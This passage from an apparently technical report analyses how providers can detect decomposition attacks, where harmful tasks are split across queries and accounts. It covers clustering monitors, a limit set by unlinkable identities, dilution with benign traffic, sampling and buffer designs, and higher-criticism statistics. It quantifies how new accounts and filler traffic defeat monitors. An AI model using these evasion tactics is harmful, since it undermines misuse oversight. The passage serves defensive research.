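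The results don't show how well the monitor would work on a large service. Even with a hundred times as much benign traffic, about one conversation in a hundred was part of an attack, whereas only one query in 50,000 is a fragment in the running example. A false-positive rate of 1.47% means the monitor wrongly refused about 400 of the 27,200 benign conversations, more than the total number of attack conversations. A provider could use the clusters to choose what people review instead of refusing requests automatically. Each mistake would then harm users less but would use some of the review budget.

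### A limit when accounts can't be linked

Clustering by subject can show that several accounts asked for related things, but not that one person received all the answers. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a more capable monitor would not remove this limit. They compare two cases in which the provider receives exactly the same requests from the same accounts in the same order. The users are strangers in the first case and share their answers in the second. The provider cannot tell the cases apart, so it must treat the requests the same way in both.

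Stopping the attack therefore means refusing some strangers as well. For an attacker who makes one attempt at each request, Sun and colleagues show that the chance of success for the least protected task is at least

max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*′)

where *B* is the average number of matched benign requests that the provider blocks, and *D*′ is the number it would have to block for full protection. A matched benign request asks for the same help as a fragment, but comes from someone who isn't collecting the other pieces. (*D*′ is a number of requests, unlike the detection probability *D*.)

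The treasure hunt shows where the formula comes from. Suppose that, besides the contestant, 100 people ask for river ports, 40 for towns with old churches and 200 for stations that closed in 1964. The contestant needs all three lists, so the provider only has to block one kind of request. Blocking the question about churches affects the fewest benign requests, so *D*′ is 40. If the provider is willing to block only ten benign requests on average, it can refuse every question about churches in a quarter of cases and allow them all in the rest. The contestant then succeeds 75% of the time. A more selective rule can't do better, because the provider can't tell the contestant's question from the other 40. With several tasks to protect, *D*′ is the sum of the smallest number for each task.

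The proof makes generous assumptions about the defender, who remembers every request, has unlimited computing power and knows exactly what each answer provides. A weaker monitor can only do worse. The result also depends on three further assumptions:

- Given everything the provider can see, the attacker's request is equally likely to be any one of the matched requests.
- Each matched request counts towards only one piece of one task, so blocking it can't protect two tasks at once.
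- The attacker can't complete the task without the pieces on the list.

The first of these three is the most important. If benign users return through accounts the provider recognises and attackers arrive through new ones, the provider can tell them apart by their history. In a test set with 91 tasks and 11,393 matched benign requests, Sun and colleagues found that full protection against a single attempt required blocking about 0.8% of the benign requests when each kind came from a stable, recognisable group, but 17.5% when every benign user also appeared to be new. In the second case, a provider that blocked only 1% of benign requests would stop fewer than 6% of attacks on the least protected task, and repeated attempts weaken protection further.

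The same paper tested eight practical monitors, including one modelled on the clustering system of Brown and colleagues, on single-attempt attacks. Monitors could flag at most 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Among those that stayed within both limits on the main test set, the best let 97.6% of attacks succeed, and the clustering monitor blocked none. Several monitors distinguished fragments from ordinary traffic well, with AUCs of about 0.97 to 0.99, but were close to chance at distinguishing them from matched benign requests once Sun and colleagues had removed a phrase that accidentally marked the benign ones.

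This explains much of the difference from the results of Brown and colleagues, whose benign traffic was general coding and web tasks not chosen to match the fragments. How well clustering works in practice depends on how many ordinary users ask for the same things as attackers. Sun and colleagues used synthetic programming tasks and benign requests written for the study, so their results don't show how common such users are on a real service.

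The limit also concerns refusing requests before the provider answers them. A provider that lets a suspicious request through can still investigate afterwards, using evidence that wasn't in the requests, such as payment records or a victim's report. It may then catch the misuse late, even if it couldn't have blocked it in time without refusing many innocent users.

The main remedies in the paper give the provider more information about who is behind each account or make new accounts harder to get. They include reliable identity linkage, reputation, payment, rate limits and credentials that prove something about a user without revealing who they are. A charge or identity check for each new account is a small burden for an ordinary customer but a larger one for someone who needs many accounts. The provider can also restrict what the answers can do, for instance by running tools in a closed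 environment. Sun and colleagues note that these measures can make a service harder to use and that people may find ways around them.

Linking accounts would also improve sampled review. Suppose 20 accounts send one fragment each and reviewers need to see three together to recognize the campaign. Reviewing sampled accounts separately never catches it, but if payment records join the accounts into four groups of five, sampling 1% of groups catches it 3.9% of the time and sampling 10% catches it 34% of the time. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by payment details, device fingerprints, login tokens and internet addresses. The signals have to be specific, though, because thousands of students may share a university's internet address, and a reviewer who reads their queries as one history could mistake unrelated questions for a campaign.

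## Dilution with benign traffic

Even when a provider can link all of one person's queries, the fragments may be a tiny share of them. Someone who sends 20 fragments may also send hundreds or thousands of harmless queries, either to hide the fragments or because they use the same account for ordinary work. Here, dilution means this mixing within one person's traffic. Other people's queries also separate the fragments, and *TwinGate* (2026) assumes that any number of them may come between two fragments. Whether dilution helps the sender depends on how the provider chooses queries for review and combines the screen's scores.

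### Sampling by rate or by account

Suppose one account sends 20 fragments among 200 queries, and reviewers recognise every fragment they read. If the provider reviews each query independently with 5% probability, it reads ten of the account's queries on average and detects the campaign with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the same fragments sit among 2,000 queries, the probability is still 64%, because the other queries don't affect each fragment's chance of being read. But the provider now reads an average of 100 queries from the account instead of ten.

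A provider that reads ten queries from every account does the same work in both cases, but its detection probability falls from 66% to 9.6%. (The 66% comes from the exact hypergeometric formula.) The loss is far greater if reviewers have to see three fragments together:

| Sampling rule | Fragments needed | *D*, 20 fragments in 200 queries | *D*, 20 fragments in 2,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of queries | 1 | 64% | 64% |
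| Ten queries per account | 1 | 66% | 9.6% |
| 5% of queries | 3 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Ten queries per account | 3 | 6.5% | 0.01% |

A fixed daily budget for the whole service behaves almost like a fixed rate. In the running example, 1,800 extra queries from one account lower the sampling rate from 1% to 0.998% and the detection probability from 18.21% to 18.18%. The sender would have to add a million queries a day to halve the rate.

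Under rate-based sampling, extra queries also give reviewers more chances to flag the account by mistake. If reviewers wrongly flag 0.1% of benign queries, an account with 1,980 harmless queries has a 9.4% chance of at least one false flag at the 5% sampling rate, compared with 0.9% for an account with 180. Reviewers may find the fragments when they look more closely at the flagged account.

Reading whole accounts also protects *D* from dilution if reviewers handle a long history as well as a short one, but language models may not. Martin and Roger found in *Classifier Context Rot* that current frontier models miss dangerous actions by coding agents more often when the transcript is longer. Pramod and colleagues cite a similar result from the study that introduced DecomposedHarm, in which inserting random benign subtasks made attacks harder to recognise. For their own benchmark, Pramod and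 colleagues built 582 transcripts with an even chance of a benign request in each gap between harmful ones. A task with seven sub-requests has six gaps, so it gains three benign requests on average, which is much lighter dilution than one fragment in 100 queries.

### Windows, totals and top scores

A provider can also combine the screen's existing scores for an account's queries and review the account if the result looks suspicious. The examples below assume that benign scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that fragments score one standard deviation higher on average. This gap corresponds to an AUC of about 0.76, which Llama Guard reached on split queries after fine-tuning.

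One method reviews only a window of recent queries, which keeps the text short enough for a language model to read. If one query in 50 is a fragment, a window of the last 100 queries holds two fragments on average. If one in 500 is a fragment, the window holds 0.2 on average, so most windows contain none, and earlier fragments have usually dropped out by the time later ones arrive.

A total or an average uses the whole history instead. Among *N* queries, *n* fragments raise the total by *nμ*, where *μ* is the average amount by which a fragment outscores a benign query. The benign scores also vary by chance. If they are independent and each has standard deviation *σ*, their total has standard deviation *σ*√*N*. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

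*nμ*/(*σ*√*N*)

The signal-to-noise ratio is the same for an average score as for a sum, because averaging divides both the signal and the noise by the number of queries, *N*. If 20 fragments each score one standard deviation higher than benign queries, the ratio is 2.0 among 100 queries and 1.0 among 400. A provider that sets its threshold to flag 1% of benign accounts would flag the campaign 37% of the time at 100 queries and 9% at 400. Quadrupling the number of queries halves the ratio, and a screen that separated fragments from benign queries twice as well would restore it.

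The provider could also keep a buffer of only the 30 most suspicious queries, which drops a fragment only when enough other queries outscore it, regardless of its age. Suppose all 20 fragments have the same score and 1% of benign queries score higher. After about 1,000 benign queries, ten have outscored the fragments, and these ten and the 20 fragments fill the buffer. Further high-scoring queries then push fragments out, and the last one leaves after about 3,000 benign queries. If only 0.1% of benign queries outscored the fragments, the last one would leave after about 30,000.

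Real fragments vary in score, so the buffer loses the least suspicious ones early and may keep the most suspicious ones for a long time. With the two bell curves described above, the buffer holds the following number of fragments on average:

| Queries in the account | Fragments among the last 30 queries | Fragments among the 30 highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.0 | 8.6 |
| 2,000 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
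| 20,000 | 0.03 | 0.5 |

The buffer holds about three times as many fragments as the window at 200 queries and about 16 times as many at 20,000, but it still loses most fragments. At 2,000 queries, a reviewer who opened the buffer would find about two fragments among 28 benign queries that also scored highly, and would have to notice that the two were connected.

### Testing a buffer on simulated users

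In their 2025 benchmark paper, Brown and colleagues tested both a window and a buffer of up to 30 queries. They simulated users who had each sent 10 to 400 queries. Benign users sent only benign queries, while each query from a harmful user had a fixed chance of being harmful, which the researchers varied to represent dilution. The fine-tuned Llama Guard scored the queries one by one. A language model then read the buffer from the most to the least suspicious query and judged whether the user was harmful.

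The window worked when at least one query in ten was harmful, but failed under heavier dilution. This is expected, because a window of 30 queries contains three harmful ones on average when the rate is one in ten. When the rate is one in 100, about three-quarters of windows contain none.

The buffer improved detection, but how much depended on the model. With the fine-tuned Llama Guard, AUC rose from 0.76 for single queries to 0.79 for users. With Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model was worse at judging queries separately but better at judging them together, which is a reason to use different models for the screen and the review.

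The paper also reports precision, with thresholds set to catch 90% of harmful queries or users:

| Harmful share of a harmful user's queries | Precision, queries judged separately | Precision, users judged from the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |

As the harmful share falls, precision for separate queries falls almost exactly in proportion, staying at about one and a half times that share. A detector with an AUC of 0.76 and normally distributed scores would do the same, because it must flag about 61% of benign queries to catch 90% of harmful ones. Dilution leaves fewer harmful queries to find among the false flags, but it doesn't make the detector worse at ranking queries.

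Brown and colleagues conclude that the buffer "dramatically outperforms" separate judgements under dilution. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because one column counts queries and the other counts users. When one in 400 of a harmful user's queries is harmful, even a user who has sent 400 queries has a 37% chance of having sent nothing harmful. A monitor can catch 90% of these users only by flagging many whose histories are entirely benign. A monitor that flagged everyone would have a precision equal to the share of harmful users in the test, whatever the dilution, and the steady figures for the buffer may reflect little more than that. The AUC results are better evidence that the buffer helps. Brown and colleagues also acknowledge that heavy dilution still raised false positives considerably for every classifier tested.

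### How faint a signal can be

Adding up the scores works badly when only a few carry a signal, and the highest score alone can miss a larger number of weak signals. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) considers how well any test can tell whether *N* scores are all noise or whether a small, unknown share of them come from a bell curve shifted upwards by *μ*. It describes a detection boundary for *μ*, based on earlier results by Ingster. As *N* grows, the best test becomes almost perfect if *μ* is above the boundary, and no test does better than guessing if it is below.

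For *n* shifted scores, with a standard deviation of 1, their formula is equivalent to

*μ* = √(ln(*N*/*n*²)), if *n* lies between the fourth root and the square root of *N*

*μ* = √(2 ln *N*) − √(2 ln *n*), if *n* is smaller

The highest of *N* benign scores is usually near √(2 ln *N*), and the highest of *n* fragment scores is near *μ* + √(2 ln *n*). In the second line, the fragments become detectable when their highest score exceeds the highest benign score. In the first line, there are enough fragments to be detected at a smaller *μ*, because they produce an unusual number of moderately high scores. If *n* is well above √*N*, the sum of all the scores is enough to detect even small shifts.

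For 20 fragments, the boundary rises slowly with dilution:

| Queries (*N*) | *μ* at the detection boundary | *μ* at the boundary for the highest score alone | *μ* for a total with a signal-to-noise ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 20,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 100 |

When the number of queries grows tenfold, detecting misuse from the total score requires a shift about three times as large, while the detection boundary moves by only 0.7 standard deviations. With so few fragments, the best possible method is little better than looking at the highest score. A provider worried about dilution should therefore focus on high scores, as the buffer does, rather than average them with the rest.

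Higher criticism is a test that succeeds wherever the best test does, without knowing *n* or *μ*. The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told a story about a young researcher pleased to find 11 significant results among 250 tests at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey suggested measuring how far the number of significant results exceeds the number expected by chance. Donoho and Jin extended this by trying many levels and keeping the largest excess:

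HC = max over *α* of √*N* × (share of scores significant at *α* − *α*)/√(*α*(1 − *α*))

A score is significant at level *α* if no more than a share *α* of benign queries would score at least as high. A provider can run the test by lowering a threshold through an account's scores and checking whether too many queries lie above it at any point.

In one of Donoho and Jin's simulations, 1,000 of a million scores were raised by 2.04 standard deviations. The sum of all the scores has a signal-to-noise ratio of only 2.0. But about 233 benign scores in a million exceed 3.5, and the raised scores add about 71 more, an excess of 4.7 standard deviations, even though no single score stands out. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, found that in 100 simulations with nearly the same numbers, the test's values with and without a signal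 were well separated.

The boundary applies to very large *N*, and an account with 2,000 queries is small by this standard. If 20 of them are fragments with *μ* = 2, well above the boundary of 1.3, about 2.7 benign queries and 3.2 fragments score above 3. The excess is 1.9 standard deviations, but the threshold that keeps false alarms at 5% is about 3.2, so the test would often miss the campaign. With *μ* = 3, ten fragments score above 3 and the excess is 6.1 standard deviations. The screen would need an AUC of about 0.98 to reach *μ* = 3, compared with 0.92 for *μ* = 2 and 0.76 for *μ* = 1. Donoho and Jin also questioned how well the theory describes small samples. They give a case above the boundary in which the expected signal would not exceed the usual level of noise even with ten billion scores.

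Higher criticism also can show only that an account contains too many high scores. It doesn't identify which queries are fragments, so reviewers would still have to read the top-scoring ones.

### When scores are not independent

The boundary formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve and are independent of each other. The bell curve assumption matters less than independence. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, derive the boundary for a much wider range of distributions and show that higher criticism remains optimal under mild conditions. A provider also has plenty of benign traffic for estimating how often a harmless query reaches a given score.

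The assumption that queries are independent is a more serious problem. People ask several questions in a row about one subject, so a student writing an essay on poisons may send 30 high-scoring queries in an afternoon. The test would treat them as 30 independent pieces of evidence, although they have a single cause.

*Properties of higher criticism under strong dependence* (Hall and Jin, 2008) examines this problem for a series of scores in which neighbours resemble one another. Short-range dependence makes little difference. Under strong dependence, higher criticism behaves as if each large block of scores contributed only one independent score. The number of signals then has to grow by a factor equal to the block length to keep performance about the same.

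Suppose an account's 400 queries come in 100 runs of four, and the benign scores within a run are identical. The standard deviation of the account's total score doubles from 20 to 40, so the signal-to-noise ratio in the earlier example falls from 1.0 to 0.5. A provider that ignored the dependence within runs would also set its threshold too low and flag too many benign accounts. It can avoid this by setting thresholds from the histories of real benign users, with their runs intact, instead of from shuffled queries.

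Hall and Jin found that, under strong dependence, comparing neighbouring scores can work better than higher criticism. A fragment might then stand out by scoring higher than the queries around it, even if its score is ordinary for the service as a whole. Their method relies on noise that changes smoothly and on knowing how far the dependence extends, and query scores may not meet either condition.

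Comparing each account with the whole service would keep flagging people such as security professionals. Comparing it with accounts used for similar work reduces these false alarms, but it also reduces detection, because the threshold is higher for someone whose ordinary work resembles their misuse.

### Remedies and their costs

Rate-based sampling removes the advantage of dilution, but it directs most reviews to heavy users, nearly all of them benign. Reviewing 5% of the queries from a hundred programmers whose agents each send 2,000 a day would take 10,000 reviews, the entire budget in the running example. Reviewing ten queries per account would take only 1,000. As a compromise, the provider could scale the number of reviews with the square root of an account's traffic. If it read ten queries from an account with 200, it would read about 32 from one with 2,000. The probability of detecting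 20 fragments in the larger account would then be 28%, compared with 9.6% for ten reviews and 64% for 100.

A top-score buffer stores 30 queries per user and needs a new judgement only when its contents change. If scores arrive in random order, the buffer changes about 156 times over 2,000 queries, whereas a window changes with every query. However, the provider has to keep users' most suspicious queries for a long time, and heavy users' buffers look worse than light users' buffers even when both are harmless. If scores follow a bell curve, the 30 highest of 100 benign queries average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, while the 30 highest of 10,000 average 3.0.

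Any method that combines scores therefore has to allow for volume. Suppose a screen gives benign queries an average score of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and gives fragments 0.5. A harmless user with 5,000 queries has a total of 100, but a campaign of 20 fragments among 200 queries has a total of only 13.6. To normalise a total, the provider subtracts the amount expected from that number of benign queries and divides by the standard deviation of the total. For a buffer, the provider needs to compare it with the buffers of benign users who sent a similar number of queries. Higher criticism already adjusts for volume. Donoho and Jin studied a version that ignores the most extreme scores, which would otherwise cause many false alarms, and found that the threshold for a 0.1% false-alarm rate stayed close to 5.0 from 1,000 scores to 125,000. Normalising protects heavy users from false flags, but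 the evidence needed to flag an account rises with its traffic, so dilution still makes a campaign harder to detect.

Dilution also makes the campaign more expensive and slower. If all queries have the same price, going from 200 queries to 2,000 multiplies the bill by ten, and 99% of the money then goes to queries that don't advance the task. At one query a minute, the campaign takes 33 hours instead of a little over three. The extra queries don't lower the detection probability under rate-based sampling, but they reduce it by a factor of seven under a rule of ten reviews per account.

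How much the extra queries burden the provider depends on who does the reviewing. At a 5% review rate, 1,800 extra queries lead to 90 extra reviews. If a model does the reviewing and each review takes about as much computation as an answer, the sender's payments for 20 queries should easily cover one review. If a person spends five minutes on each review, one sender could take up seven and a half hours, most of a reviewer's working day.

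Some senders pay nothing extra for harmless traffic because they would have sent it anyway or because other people pay for it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns to copy Claude's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk and training other models on them. The company attributes more than 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three AI laboratories. The laboratories bought access to Claude from commercial proxy services that resell it. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with unrelated requests from its customers, which made detection harder. The customers presumably paid for their own requests, so the service may have made money from the dilution.

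A provider can treat unusual volume as a warning sign and look more closely at accounts whose traffic rises suddenly or far exceeds that of similar customers. This needs only a count of queries, but it also flags honest customers who have just started using an agent. If 1% of 50,000 active accounts crossed the threshold each day, reading 20 queries from each would use the whole daily budget of 10,000 reviews. Each account in a large operation can also have ordinary volume. The campaigns that Anthropic describes averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could exceed in a day. According to Anthropic, the signs that exposed them were a very large number of similar prompts aimed at a few abilities, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and the company could see most of these only by comparing accounts.
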